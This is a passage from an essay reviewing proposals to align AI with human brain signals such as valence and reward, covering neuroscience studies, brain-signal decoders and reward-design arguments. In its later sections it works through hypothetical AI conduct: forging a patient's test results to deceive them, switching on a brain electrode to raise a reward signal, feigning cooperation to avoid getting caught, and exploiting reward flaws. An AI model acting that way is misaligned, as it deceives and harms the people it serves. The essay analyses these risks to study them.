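where the operations apply from right to left: the person perceives the state, the valence functions respond, and the brain combines the responses. (This π has nothing to do with an agent's policy, for which the same letter is usual.) The function puts all states of the world in order, with ties allowed. If *U* is the AI's utility function, which gives each state a number for how much the AI favours it, then the human and the AI are aligned if

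for all *x* and *y* in *X*, π(*x*) ≥ π(*y*) ⟺ *U*(*x*) ≥ *U*(*y*).

The AI ranks any two states in the same order as the person's combined valence does. Suppose the person has just three valence functions, and α adds them up.

| State of the world | Company | Food | Pain | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daughter visits, poor lunch | 6 | −1 | −2 | 3 |
| No visitor, good lunch | −2 | 4 | −2 | 0 |
| No visitor, poor lunch, more morphine | −2 | −1 | 0 | −3 |

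Under Worley's definition, an aligned AI ranks the visit first, the good lunch second and the morphine third. But the definition only covers the order, which isn't enough when the AI is unsure what its actions will lead to. Suppose it can either provide the lunch for certain or take a gamble with a 40% chance of the visit and a 60% chance of the morphine. By the patient's numbers, the gamble is worth −0.6 on average, so the lunch is better. An AI that assigns 10, 1 and 0 to the three states ranks them in the same order, but it values the gamble at 4 and the lunch at 1, so it gambles. The definition still counts this AI as aligned. A repaired definition would have to require the AI's values to match the patient's in the sizes of the gaps as well as the order, and the valence signals would have to measure those sizes reliably.

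A more serious problem is that π depends on the world only through what the person perceives. If an actor impersonates the daughter so well that the patient never notices, the score is still 3. Many people would say the patient wanted to see their daughter and didn't get to. Worley considers dropping *H*(*X*) and letting the valence functions act on the world directly, but a brain can respond only to what reaches it, so the actor's visit would still score as high as the daughter's. *X* also contains the states in which the AI has switched on the electrode, and nothing in the formula excludes them.

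Worley acknowledges other limits. The model contains more order than anyone's actual preferences do, because no finite brain could compare all possible states. It leaves out time, as if a person could find the best state in one step, although the available states change while the person is thinking. It describes values at a moment rather than over a life, gives no method for finding better or ideal values, and does not deal with personal identity. Worley suspects that some of these limits may not be defects, because lasting or ideal values may not exist. Worley also calls the project a "bet" that neuroscience will confirm the constructive account.

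Worley prefers this approach partly because valence is in principle observable, so the remaining problems belong to neuroscience, not philosophy. Neuroscience might reveal how a brain weighs company against pain, but it could not settle whether a visit from an actor posing as someone's daughter is as good as a visit from the daughter herself.

### Whether a life full of reward would be good

Butlin's *AI Alignment and Human Reward* describes many ways people value things, any of which an AI could learn. People choose things, desire them, believe them to be good, take pleasure in them, and store values for them in the brain without being aware of it. To choose among these, Butlin proposes the test that a life scoring highly on the chosen measure must be good for the person living it.

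Butlin applies the test to the human reward function, defined as a person's innate disposition to treat certain things as valuable when learning what else is valuable. Food, sex and some kinds of social contact count positively, and injury and illness count negatively. Ice cream, books and particular friendships are not included because people have to learn to value them. The reward function therefore contains a person's most basic values, in the sense that the person learns all other values from them and would have learned different ones in different circumstances.

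Butlin judges whether a high-reward life would be good by comparing it with goods from the philosophical literature on well-being, such as pleasure, happiness, friendship, virtue, knowledge, achievement and excellence in work or play. A high-reward life would have plenty of food, little physical suffering, and good relationships if strong social rewards require real ones. Knowledge and achievement are the most likely to be missing. But some researchers think that progress in learning is itself rewarding, which is close to the commenter's guess about curiosity. If so, a high-reward life would include a lot of learning.

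Butlin also gives reasons for pessimism. In the standard theory of reinforcement learning, reward comes from the agent's environment. But nothing outside a person's head supplies reward, so the brain has to work it out from what the person senses. The computer scientist Andrew Barto concluded that the learning agent is a sort of little man inside the mind, and that the rest of the brain is part of his environment. On this view, electrical stimulation of the brain is just another change in that environment, and it could provide a life of very high reward.

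A related problem is whether pleasure is the reward, only signals reward, or is one kind of reward among several. If pleasure is the reward, then any very pleasant life is high in reward, including one spent in the Experience Machine, the philosopher Robert Nozick's imaginary device that gives its user whatever experiences they like. This does not follow on the other two views. Butlin adds that people may have no single reward function, because the brain seems to use several systems to learn values, and that reinforcement learning may be the wrong model of human choice.

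The pessimistic points seem stronger. The hopeful picture depends on people being able to get high social reward only from real friends, and an AI with an electrode could make that false. Butlin's test is still valuable because it makes the normative assumption explicit. The list of goods comes from philosophers thinking about good lives, not from the reward function, so anyone who uses the test already has the standard that the reward function was supposed to provide.

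### Feelings attached to concepts

An AI that uses brain signals as data can avoid some of these problems. In *Defining Human Values for Value Learners*, Sotala (2016) looks for a definition of values that such an AI could use. He begins by criticizing the economists' notion of preference, which treats a preference as a black box that takes in a situation and outputs a choice.

One of Sotala's examples is a task for children called Less Is More. A child sees a tray of five treats and a tray of two, points at one, and receives the treats on the other. Three-year-olds often point at the five treats even though they understand the rule, so their choices alone would suggest that they prefer fewer treats. Another example is American property law, which used to give landowners unlimited control of the space above their land. Aeroplanes made this unworkable, and in 1946 the Supreme Court upheld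 a decision by Congress to treat the airways as public. An AI that knew people had favoured unlimited ownership, but not why, could not have predicted that they would accept the change.

Sotala's alternative uses the distinction between reward and value in reinforcement learning. A value function estimates the reward an agent can expect from a given situation onwards. To learn such a function, a brain has to group situations that lead to similar rewards, and Sotala suggests that this is what concepts are for. A DeepMind program that learned to play 49 Atari games did something similar. When it played Space Invaders, its internal representation placed screens with similar value close together even if they looked different, and kept apart screens that looked alike but differed in value.

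On this definition, human values are concepts that cover situations in which a person has received reward and that they have come to value for their own sake. The brain stores at least part of the value function as affect, the good or bad feeling that comes with a concept. For example, a patient may like the thought of home because of many good evenings there, and still like it after those evenings stop.

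Sotala supports this with studies in which feelings predict attitudes and behaviour. In a survey of American adults, for example, people's feelings about nuclear power predicted whether they supported it, even after accounting for their general outlook. Such findings make it plausible that feelings guide choice, but they come from questionnaires. Sotala acknowledges that the framework does not yet cover the neuroscience in depth. Its basis in the brain is mainly theoretical, and the AI might be able to map much of what a person feels by asking them.

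Because wanting and liking can occur separately, Sotala has to choose between them, and chooses liking. Sotala's reason is an intuition that wanting without liking is closer to compulsion than to what matters to people. Most people would probably agree, especially after reading about rats that climb barriers to reach an electrified rod. This is still a normative assumption, which Sotala presents as a preliminary conjecture.

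The AI would first find out what rewards a particular person, then map the person's concepts and the feelings attached to them, and use the map to rank possible outcomes. If it was unsure about an outcome, it could estimate how much reward the person would get from living in it, and from this predict how the person would come to value it. As a safeguard, Sotala also proposes that the AI judge its own planned actions by the same values, so it would not be allowed to rewrite the person's brain if doing so went against those values.

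The safeguard is better than using the signal as a goal because it depends on how the patient feels about the electrode now, not on how the patient would feel with it switched on. But in uncertain cases, the AI relies on predicted feelings. If a patient has never thought about brain stimulation and has no settled feeling about it, the AI would estimate the reward of living with the electrode, find it very high, and predict that the patient would come to value it. The proposal is safe only if present feelings take priority over predicted ones and the AI asks the patient when the patient has no settled feeling.

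Sotala also notes that the framework leaves out the less emotional kinds of moral reasoning and is too vague to make new predictions. It can describe an addict's wish to quit as a bad feeling about being a drug user, but it does not fully explain why the addict takes the drug anyway.

### Valence as movement up a slope

Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, look for the origin of valence in animals much simpler than humans. Like Armstrong and Mindermann, they hold that behaviour alone cannot reveal values, because it also depends on beliefs. Bodily signals alone cannot reveal values either, since a racing heart may be welcome if a person attributes it to romantic attraction and unwelcome if they attribute it to exercise. They conclude that an aligned AI has to model how people's feelings arise from the state of their bodies.

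Taxis is movement towards or away from something, as when a worm crawls towards the smell of food. Sennesh and Ramstead propose that valence first evolved to guide such movement, and that brains later used the same method to steer the body's internal state. An animal that is getting warmer or less hungry is then moving through a "space" of temperature and energy in much the way that a worm moves through soil. Their formula for the reward at time *t* is

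*r*(*t*) ≈ d/d*t* log γ(*z*(*t*); β(*t*)).

Here *z* is the animal's position and γ is the density of attractive things there, while β stands for how much each of them matters to the body at the moment. The logarithm makes the signal depend on relative change, so a smell that doubles in strength from 1 to 2 gives as big a signal as one that goes from 10 to 20. If the animal's needs stay the same in the meantime, the formula becomes

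*r*(*t*) = ∇log γ · d*z*/d*t* = (steepness of the slope) × (speed) × cos θ,

where θ is the angle between the animal's heading and the steepest way up. The reward is positive when the worm heads uphill, zero when it moves sideways and negative when it heads downhill. It is also zero when the worm sits still on top of the food.

This limits the signal's use as a goal. With constant needs, the total reward of a journey is log γ at the end minus log γ at the start. A worm that goes from a smell of strength 1 to one of strength 8 collects about 2.1, whether it crawls straight there or wanders, and it collects nothing more by staying. The signal therefore shows whether things are getting better for the worm but not how good they are, so an AI would need to know the landscape, γ.

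Sennesh and Ramstead suggest that an AI could learn the landscape by watching an animal move across it. In their model the worm follows the slope with some random wandering,

d*z*/d*t* = ∇log γ + √2 × noise.

In the long run, an animal that moves like this spends time in each place in proportion to γ. If its needs stayed the same, a long enough record of its position would therefore show which places attract it and how strongly.

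They chose the roundworm *C. elegans* to test the idea because its whole nervous system has been mapped and because, by their account, it does not learn to associate events over time. A mouse may run towards a sound because it has learned that food comes next. The worm responds to the smell present now, so nobody has to separate its values from its expectations.

Testing the equation on a worm is sensible, but it avoids the problem of beliefs because a worm has hardly any. Sennesh and Ramstead say that a model for humans would need many more dimensions, as well as learned associations and an understanding of other minds. They also note that direct evidence for this kind of signal in vertebrates is limited. The worm's tracks can't rule out Armstrong and Mindermann's anti-rational reading either, though evolution makes that reading very unlikely for a worm looking for food.

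### Human drives as a template

In *Reward Function Design*, Byrnes (2025) asks what kind of reward function would produce an AI that isn't ruthless, and takes human social instincts as the main evidence that one exists. Byrnes does not propose that an AI should read anyone's brain. The future AI Byrnes has in mind would learn roughly as the brain does, with a fixed reward function and a learned value function that it would use to judge its plans.

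Most reward functions in AI are what Byrnes calls "behaviourist", meaning they depend only on actions and events visible from outside. Byrnes argues that these reward functions will eventually lead to AI that pretends to cooperate. Programmers can punish only the lies they notice, so the AI learns to avoid getting caught. Many human rewards, by contrast, depend on thoughts. For example, someone may realise an hour after a conversation that a puzzling remark was a compliment, and feel pleased at the thought alone.

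Fear of spiders illustrates how a brain could do this. Genes can build a detector for a spider in view, but not for a spider that a person knows is behind the sofa. If only the built-in detector produced bad feelings, people would learn to stop those feelings by closing their eyes. Byrnes suggests that the brain therefore also has a learned predictor. It learns which ideas accompany visible spiders, and it triggers real negative reward when those ideas come up with no spider in view.

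Compassion may work similarly. Built-in detectors for faces, voices and touch train a model that recognises when other people are present. When nobody is there, the model stops learning but keeps working, and it responds even to the thought of someone suffering. That would explain why most people do not learn that they can wrong an absent friend without consequence. It would also explain why Byrnes would refuse to destroy a distant planet of happy aliens in exchange for a bubble tea, even if nobody would find out.

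The idea is promising because it identifies a specific difference between human drives and the rewards engineers usually write. But the neuroscience is still a sketch, as Byrnes acknowledges, and some human drives are not worth copying. In one of Byrnes's examples, someone mocks a stranger's skinny jeans and feels proud, because friends who prefer baggy ones would approve. People whose drives are extremely strong or weak tend to have serious psychological problems, and Byrnes expects engineers could find good settings for an AI's drives only by trial and error. An AI that behaves well in tests might also turn out to feel compassion for other AIs but not for humans.

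Programmers also face a dilemma about how closely the AI's desires should follow its reward function. If training continues for too long, the AI learns to exploit any mistake in the function. For example, an AI rewarded for positive feedback might kidnap people's families to get it. If training stops too early, the AI's desires depend on what it happened to experience first. Byrnes illustrates the gap between desires and reward with people who avoid an addictive drug because they don't want to become addicted. The drug would produce high reward, but their learned values lead them to reject the plan before they try it. Some people with an addiction take naltrexone, a medicine that blocks the effects of opioids, and so in a sense edit their own reward function. The person would see this as a success, but a programmer who had written the reward function would see an agent that had escaped it.

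When a commenter suggested some ready-made goals for safe AI, Byrnes replied that a goal in words or mathematics is not yet a reward function, which has to be runnable code. "Care about people" doesn't specify how the code would find people in a world model that the AI has learned for itself. People would be latent variables, which the AI infers rather than observes directly, and nothing in the model would be labeled. Human brains solve this problem with inborn detectors, and an engineer who copies human compassion would have to give the AI an equivalent.

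## Reading brain signals and using them to train machines

Using a brain signal as a goal or as data requires measuring brains, which copying human drives does not. Several research groups have trained machines with real recordings, mostly using three methods. Electroencephalography (EEG) records the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. It detects changes quickly but locates them imprecisely. Functional near-infrared spectroscopy (fNIRS) shines infrared light through the skull to measure blood oxygen in the outer part of the brain. Functional MRI (fMRI), the source of most of the evidence for a common currency, covers the whole brain but requires the person to lie still in a scanner.

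These methods measure voltages and oxygen levels. Turning those measurements into something a machine can learn from requires a decoder, a program that learns to match recordings with labels that someone has to supply, such as "good" and "bad".

### A robot that fails on purpose

A group at Tufts University hopes to let people teach machines without speaking or pressing buttons. In *Mapping Neural Signals to Agent Performance*, Santaniello, Sassaroli and colleagues (2025) proposed using the "intrinsic human reward system" for this, and recorded 25 people with an fNIRS headband over the prefrontal cortex. The headband is practical, but its light can't reach the ventral striatum, one of the two regions where Bartra and colleagues found the most consistent signs of value.

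The participants watched or controlled a robot arm that moves a block, a game about landing a spacecraft, or the game Flappy Bird. When they were only watching, a program began each attempt by performing the task well and sometimes switched to performing it badly. The robot arm's failures ranged from moving smoothly to the wrong place to jerking about or throwing the block. The experimenters labelled everything after the switch as bad. For a finer label, they measured how far each action was from what ten near-optimal programs would have done. Neither label used the participants' own opinions of the robot.

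Santaniello, Russell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reinforcement Learning from Neural Feedback*, reported how well the decoders worked, using the F1 score. This combines precision (how many of the moments that the decoder calls bad really are bad) with recall (how many of the bad moments it finds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Across all the tasks, the average decoder score was 0.67 for two classes (good or bad) and 0.46 for three (good, poor or worst), where 1 is perfect. The two-class score was highest for people who watched the robot.

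| Whose recordings the decoder had to judge | F1, two classes | F1, three classes |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| People whose other recordings it had trained on | 0.72 | 0.50 |
| New people | 0.54 | 0.33 |
| New people, after training on a fifth of their data | 0.57 | 0.41 |

The decoders clearly learned something, but most of it applied only to the people they were trained on. Models that predicted the size of the robot's error seemed to do even better, explaining about 80% of the variation within the same group, but they also failed on new people. Each prediction used several seconds of recording, and neighbouring segments overlapped, so some of this success may come from recognising a segment of the recording rather than an evaluation. Participants described watching the spacecraft and the bird as boring, which may also have weakened the signal.

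### What the robot learned from the signal

In *An offline approach to fNIRS-guided reinforcement learning for robot behavior* (Santaniello, Brower and colleagues, 2026), the group used the decoders to train a simulated robot arm. They worked from stored recordings of 21 people who had watched or steered the arm. The arm had to find a black cube, pick it up and place it. In the watching condition, a near-optimal policy chose the actions, but the experimenters forced about half of them to be poor. The decoders had F1 scores of 0.67 to 0.72 for two classes and 0.47 to 0.50 for three.

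The researchers compared three places where the decoder's output could enter the learning process:

- **The reward** that the arm received for an action.
- **The action value**, the arm's estimate of all the reward it will eventually collect if it takes that action now.
- **The priority** of a stored moment, which affects how often the arm goes back over it while learning.

For classifiers, they used the same formula each time,

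*n* = (*x* + *c* × μ) × β,

where *x* is the quantity to adjust, *c* is the decoder's confidence, μ is the typical size of that quantity for the class the decoder chose, and β sets the overall strength.

Adjusting the action values helped most, whether alone or together with the priority and reward. Adjusting only the priority gave a modest improvement, and adjusting only the reward made hardly any difference. The researchers think action values worked best because they affect the policy most directly.

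Scale may also matter. In this type of learning, the arm moves its action values towards a target, which is the reward just received plus the discounted value expected next. Adding 5 to the reward therefore has the same effect as adding 5 to the target. But the size of the formula's adjustment depends on the average values of the quantity it adjusts. Suppose good actions have an average action value of 10 and bad ones 2, while their average rewards are 0.2 and 0.1. With a confidence of 0.7, the choice between "good" and "bad" changes an action value by 5.6 but a reward by only 0.07. If the real numbers were anything like this, the reward version had little chance of working.

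To check that the brain recordings were responsible for the improvement, the researchers randomly flipped some of the decoder's outputs. The benefit from adjusting action values shrank as they flipped more outputs, while the reward version stayed about as good as the baseline. This is decent evidence that the decoder's outputs contained useful information.

But in the watching condition, the experimenters already knew which actions were poor because they had made the robot perform them. They could have given the arm those labels directly, without a headband, and correct labels would probably have taught it more than a decoder that was often wrong. Santaniello and colleagues assume that people judge the robot as a near-optimal policy would, though they acknowledge that the labels are "not guaranteed to reflect the participant's true judgment". The assumption would fail for somebody who prefers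 a slow, gentle arm to an efficient one. The decoder could also have been responding to attention, since a jerking robot is hard to ignore. The arm also kept its ordinary reward for the cube task throughout, so the brain signal was helping it reach a goal that the experimenters had chosen.

### Responses to noticing a mistake

EEG offers a signal that seems closer to a person's own judgement. When people notice a mistake, their brains automatically produce an electrical response called an error-related potential. Kim, Shin and Lee (2025), in *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, used this response to train a simulated robot arm to move a red can without hitting a lemon, a cereal box, a bottle or some bread. A decoder estimated the probability *p* that an observer's brain had registered an error. The arm received a reward of 1 − *p*, combined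 with rewards for success and penalties for collisions.

Late in training, this arm succeeded in 39% of attempts. An arm with only the success reward and collision penalties never succeeded, and one with a detailed hand-designed reward succeeded in 54%. The Tufts researchers describe their reward result as consistent with this study, but the two seem to conflict, since a reward based on brain signals made a large difference here and almost none at Tufts. The Tufts arm used a learning method with a good record on its task, so it may have needed less help.

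A follow-up tested how much weight the signal should get. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, changed the formula so that an uncertain decoder has no effect:

total reward = task reward + α × (0.5 − *p*)

The arm succeeded in 22% of attempts when α was 0, 37% when it was 0.3 and 14% when it was 0.5. It had the fewest collisions at the highest weight, and the researchers suggest that a strong, noisy error signal made it too cautious. An arm that barely moves rarely does anything that looks like a mistake. The results varied a lot between runs, so the best weight is uncertain. In the earlier study, which used the other formula, the highest weight tested (0.7) worked best.

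A bigger problem with both studies is that the EEG came from a public dataset of 12 people who had watched a different, real robot. They never saw the simulated arm, so their brains could not have reacted to how close it came to the cereal box. If the researchers matched the recordings to the arm's behaviour, they needed another rule to decide when the arm had made a mistake, and the judgement came from that rule. Without such a match, the signal was unrelated to what the arm was doing. The experiments are useful tests of whether a robot can learn from noisy feedback, but they are weak evidence that it learned anyone's preferences. As at Tufts, the labels came from the robot's errors, because the decoder learned to call a recording an error whenever the trial contained one.

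### A brain scan as a check on honesty

An older fMRI experiment comes closer to economic value. It concerns public goods, such as a cleaner lake, which everyone can enjoy whether or not they pay. Suppose cleaning a lake costs $50, and a clean lake would be worth $9 to each of six people and $1 to each of four others. The total benefit is $58, so the group should clean it. But if those who value the lake more have to pay more, all six have a reason to claim that it is worth only $1 to them. If they all do, the lake stays dirty.

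Economists have proved that no set of rules based only on what people report can always meet four conditions: the group makes the best choice, honesty is everyone's best strategy, the payments cover the cost, and nobody expects to lose by taking part. In *Using Neural Measures of Economic Value to Solve the Public Goods Free-Rider Problem*, Krajbich and colleagues (2009) avoided this limit by adding a brain scan. They told each participant what an imaginary public good was worth to them, either low ($0 to $2) or high ($8 to $10), and paid them accordingly if the group bought it. A decoder predicted from the participant's brain activity whether the value was low or high. The participant then reported a value, and paid more tax if the report and the prediction disagreed.

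The decoder did not have to be very accurate to make lying unprofitable. Suppose a lie saves someone $2, and they face a $12 penalty whenever the decoder disagrees with what they say. A decoder that is right 60% of the time disagrees with an honest person 40% of the time and with a liar 60% of the time. Lying therefore adds 20% of $12, or $2.40, to the expected penalty, which is more than the $2 it saves.

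In a first experiment with 14 people, the decoder was right 60% of the time, and the researchers told this figure to the 10 participants in the main experiment. In that experiment, the decoder was right only 56% of the time, with a standard error of 4 percentage points, which is hard to distinguish from guessing. The participants thought it had been right 64% of the time. They reported their values honestly in nearly every round, and the group achieved 93% of the benefit possible with full information. In theory, the best rules without a scan would achieve 23%.

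People's beliefs about the decoder produced this impressive gain, even though the decoder was poor. They received no feedback during the experiment, so its real accuracy could not affect what they did. The arrangement also gives both types of participant a positive expected payoff when accuracy is above 60%, but the decoder in the main experiment was less accurate than that.

The experimenters had also assigned each person a value and shown it on a screen, so the scan did not discover anyone's values. The decoder learned to distinguish brain activity when people saw a low number from activity when they saw a high one, and it may have picked up the sight of the number as much as any feeling about the money. This makes it hard to extend the method to real public goods. In a Caltech statement, Antonio Rangel, one of the researchers, imagined scanning a random sample of people who would benefit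 from a new highway instead of holding a vote on it. Nobody has assigned those people a value for the highway, so a decoder would first need labels from somewhere else, perhaps from what they say or what they would pay.

### Brain data alongside human ratings

Developers of language models already train them on human judgements, usually by asking people to rate or compare answers. They train a reward model to predict these ratings, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. Donoso (2026), in *A New Strategy for Artificial Intelligence*, proposes to add brain recordings to this process and calls the result "reinforcement learning from human brain". The training would maximise the average of

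*r*(*x*, *y*) + α*B*(*x*, *y*) − β log [π(*y*|*x*) / π₀(*y*|*x*)],

where *x* is the user's request and *y* is the model's answer. The first term, *r*, is the predicted rating, and *B* is a number from a brain signal related to valuation. The last term discourages the new policy, π, from moving too far from the original one, π₀. The weights α and β set how much the last two terms count.

During training, a model produces far more answers than people could read in a scanner, so a second model would usually have to predict *B*. Donoso also suggests other uses for the recordings, such as giving more weight to a rating when the rater's brain activity indicates confidence. The proposal includes no experiment. Donoso works at Ouroboros Neurotechnologies, a company in a field that would benefit from the idea, although the paper does discuss the cost, noise and privacy problems of brain data.

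Donoso's main argument is that ratings leave out much of what happens in the brain while people evaluate something. That is surely true, but the formula needs a way to handle disagreement between ratings and brain signals. Suppose an honest answer has a rating of 3 and a signal of 1, while a flattering answer has a signal of 4 but a rating of only 2 because the raters noticed the flattery and marked it down. Ignoring the last term, the honest answer scores higher when α is 0.2 (3.2 to 2.8), and the flattering one scores higher when α is 0.5 (4 to 3.5). The brain data can't show whether to trust the ratings or the signal, so the engineer makes that choice by setting α.

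*NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024), a long survey of what neuroscience could contribute, describes a different advantage. A choice shows only the result of a decision, whereas brain data may show how the person reached it. A model could learn more from both, much as a pupil learns more from a worked solution than from the answer alone. Some evidence supports this, since speech models trained further on fMRI recordings of people listening to stories became better at tasks that depend on meaning. But when other researchers tried the same with language models and recordings of people making moral decisions, they found no benefit. Mineault and colleagues think there may have been too little data, and conclude that nobody has yet clearly demonstrated a use directly relevant to AI safety.

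They think brain data would be worth collecting when behaviour cannot reveal the information, or when brain data provide more information for the money. The second condition is hard to meet. By one estimate, many kinds of visible behaviour convey up to about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. The highest rate in their survey, 16.9 bits per second, came from a type of EEG spelling system that they consider less relevant to training AI. Implanted electrodes reached 13.3 for decoding speech, fMRI 6.95 for decoding text, and fNIRS only 0.078. At that last rate, an fNIRS headband needs about 13 seconds to convey one yes or no, which is longer than it takes to press a button.

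The first situation matters more for a patient who can't speak. Here the survey suggests working out the brain's reward from its prediction errors. In the simple formula for lunch, δ = *r* − *V*, so

*r* = δ + *V*.

The reward is the expectation plus the prediction error, so if a patient expected 5 from Tuesday's lunch and the error was +5, the reward was 10. Researchers would need to measure the error and know the expectation. Mineault and colleagues warn that the relevant cells carry a mixture of signals, which depend on the state of the body and change over time. The method needs no labels, but it depends on the theory that dopamine signals a prediction error. If Berridge and Robinson are right that dopamine makes things wanted, the calculation would not give the reward.

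### How labels give a signal its meaning

Apart from this method, the outputs of every decoder described here get their meaning from labels that came from outside the recordings. Suppose researchers record the hospital patient's brain for a week, then train four decoders on the recordings, each with different labels.

| Source of the labels | What a high reading then predicts |
|---|---|
| Whether the treatment followed the guidelines | The treatment follows the guidelines |
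| The nurse's notes on the patient's comfort | The nurse would call the patient comfortable |
| The patient's choices | The patient would choose this again |
| The patient's hourly ratings | The patient would rate this hour highly |

The brain activity is the same for all four decoders, so they differ only because of their labels. Training treats any disagreement with the label as a mistake by the decoder. If the patient enjoyed an afternoon alone and the nurse wrote "uncomfortable", the second decoder will learn to read that afternoon's brain activity as discomfort. A better scanner would help the decoder predict the nurse's labels more accurately, but it wouldn't correct those labels.

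The patient's own ratings are the most sensible labels for an AI that is supposed to serve the patient. Behaviour-based value learning uses the same sort of evidence, so a decoder trained on these ratings still depends on behaviour as its source of values. A decoder trained while the patient could talk can still be very useful, because it might keep working after the patient loses the ability to speak and give new ratings. But the patient could then no longer tell anyone when the decoder was wrong.

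## Why a goal about brain states leads to acting on brains

Better labels would make a decoder more accurate, but an AI could do harm even with a perfect one. Suppose the hospital's decoder always reads the patient's reward signal correctly, and an engineer tells the AI to keep that signal as high as possible. The argument that this will go wrong has four premises:

1. The AI ranks outcomes by a signal in the patient's brain.
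2. Some action on the patient's brain or perceptions raises that signal more cheaply than improving the patient's situation would.
3. An AI that is good at optimising will find this action and take it.
4. The patient does not want it.

If all four are true, the AI will act on the patient's brain against the patient's wishes, even though its equipment and reasoning have no faults.

The engineer decides whether the AI ranks outcomes by a brain signal. The AI does so if the signal is its goal, or if it follows Worley's formula, which scores a state of the world by the valence it produces in the person perceiving it. The argument doesn't apply to an AI that uses the signal only as data, or to one that has its own reward function, with human drives only as a template, because neither ranks outcomes by the signal. The argument's other premises depend on facts about brains, AI and what people want.

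### Three things to do about an illness

Suppose the patient is seriously ill, and the AI can do one of three things. It can give a treatment that works 60% of the time, and the patient will know if it fails. It can forge the test results and hide the symptoms with painkillers, which convinces the patient 90% of the time. Or it can switch on the electrode, which always raises the reward signal to 40 but leaves the patient aware of being ill. Being well counts for 10 points, and so does believing it. The belief also raises the reward signal to 10.

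| Action | Average score if the goal is that the patient is well | If the goal is that the patient perceives being well | If the goal is a high reward signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure the illness | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Convince the patient that it is cured | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| Stimulate the reward system | 0 | 0 | 40 |

An AI with a goal about the patient's health tries the treatment. An AI with a goal about perceived states prefers the forgery, and would switch to the treatment only if it worked more than 90% of the time. An AI with a goal about the signal ranks the electrode first. The figure of 40 is invented, but any figure above 9 gives the same ranking.

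These scores are for a single moment. Over a longer period, the illness matters even if the goal is the signal, because a dead patient has no signal. Suppose the patient will live for 20 years if cured and for two if not, and the AI adds up the yearly scores. The treatment is then worth 0.6 × 10 × 20 = 120, the electrode 40 × 2 = 80, and the forgery 0.9 × 10 × 2 = 18. The treatment scores highest of the three, but treating the patient and leaving the electrode on scores higher still, at 0.6 × 40 × 20 + 0.4 × 40 × 2 = 512. This AI would keep the patient healthy so that it could stimulate the brain for longer.

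### Electrodes in rats and people

The example assumes that an electrode can raise the signal far more than good news does. The evidence for this goes back to James Olds and Peter Milner's work in the 1950s. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, Olds noticed that a rat kept returning to the spot in an open field where its brain had been electrically stimulated. The researchers built a device that let the rat switch on the current itself, and the rat worked energetically and persistently for it.

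The psychiatrist Robert Heath later gave similar controls to people. One was a 24-year-old man known as B-19, whom Heath was trying to "cure" of depression and of his attraction to men. B-19 pressed the button some 1,500 times in a three-hour session and protested vigorously when it ended. Heath wrote that the stimulation gave B-19 feelings of pleasure, alertness and warmth, according to Scientific American's *New Pleasure Circuit Found in the Brain*. Others doubt that he enjoyed it. Berridge, in the BBC's *The science of addiction*, describes strong sexual arousal, but another Scientific American article notes that B-19 never expressed any real contentment while pressing the button.

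Berridge and Kringelbach, in *Building a neuroscience of pleasure and well-being* (2011), suspect that so-called pleasure electrodes produced little true pleasure in rats or people, and perhaps only wanting. If they are right, an AI that maximised liking would need a method other than electrodes. One method that works in rats is to inject tiny amounts of certain drugs into "hedonic hotspots", which makes the animals show more liking for a sweet taste, though they still have to be given the sugar.

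In a more recent case, a patient's reported happiness rose and fell with the voltage applied to his brain. Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?* describes a 33-year-old German man with electrodes in his nucleus accumbens to treat obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety. When he needed a new battery, the neurologist Matthis Synofzik tried several settings and asked him to rate his feelings out of 10. At 1 volt his happiness was around 2 and his anxiety 8. At 4 volts his happiness was 10 and he had no anxiety. At 5 volts the feeling was "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. They agreed on 3 volts. The next day the patient asked to go home a "little happier", and Synofzik refused because permanent rapture might not be healthy.

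An AI that maximised this man's happiness ratings would have chosen 4 volts, and he might well have been grateful. His case is good evidence that stimulation works, but it counts against the claim that people do not want it.

*Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain. Her doctors had implanted it to relieve chronic pain, but it also gave her erotic sensations. According to Nautilus, she spent whole days stimulating herself, lost interest in her husband and children, and gave herself an irregular heartbeat. She developed an open sore on the finger she used to adjust the current. After two years, her family pressed her to get help.

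Most electrodes don't do this. The psychiatrist Thomas Schläpfer, who stimulates another part of the reward system to treat depression, told Nautilus that the worst reaction to too much current was a tingling like the effect of too much coffee. The treatment also costs about $20,000 for the device and another $50,000 to $100,000 for the operation and hospital care, which is a lot to pay for an effect that ordinary pleasures might match. But the hospital patient already has an electrode, and forging test results costs almost nothing. The argument needs only one cheap action, so the premise that one exists seems safe.

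### Machines built to make people happy

In 2002 Bill Hibbard proposed building future superintelligent machines to maximise human happiness. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (Heylighen, 2026) recounts the dispute that followed. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the risks of AI, asked how such a machine would measure its success. If it counted smiling faces, the most efficient plan would be to fill the universe with molecule-sized smileys. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a similar point about simple goals, using the example of an AI told to make paperclips that ends up turning people into paperclips too. Hibbard and others answered that a machine which reduced happiness to smileys could hardly count as intelligent.

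Reading brains would stop the AI from making smileys, which have no reward signal and so would gain it nothing, but not from using the electrode, which produces the real signal. Hibbard's answer also seems to conflate knowing what people meant with acting on it. The AI that forges the patient's test results has to know that the patient is still ill to forge them well. That knowledge helps it deceive the patient and does not lower its score.

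Heylighen thinks language models are different because they absorb human values along with the rest of human writing. This is plausible for a chatbot asked in ordinary words to cheer up a patient, but much less reassuring for an AI that learns by trial and error to raise a number.

### Rewards from the world and from users

Silver and Sutton (2025), two pioneers of reinforcement learning, expect AI to learn mostly in that way. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* argues that an AI trained on human judgements can't discover strategies that the judges don't appreciate. Silver and Sutton prefer "grounded" rewards, which measure what happens after the AI acts, such as a user's heart rate or exam results. Users can also supply these rewards by reporting how a cake tasted or how bad a headache is. Silver and Sutton think this would lead to better help than having an expert judge the recipe or treatment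 in advance. Their long list of possible signals includes hunger, pleasure and pain.

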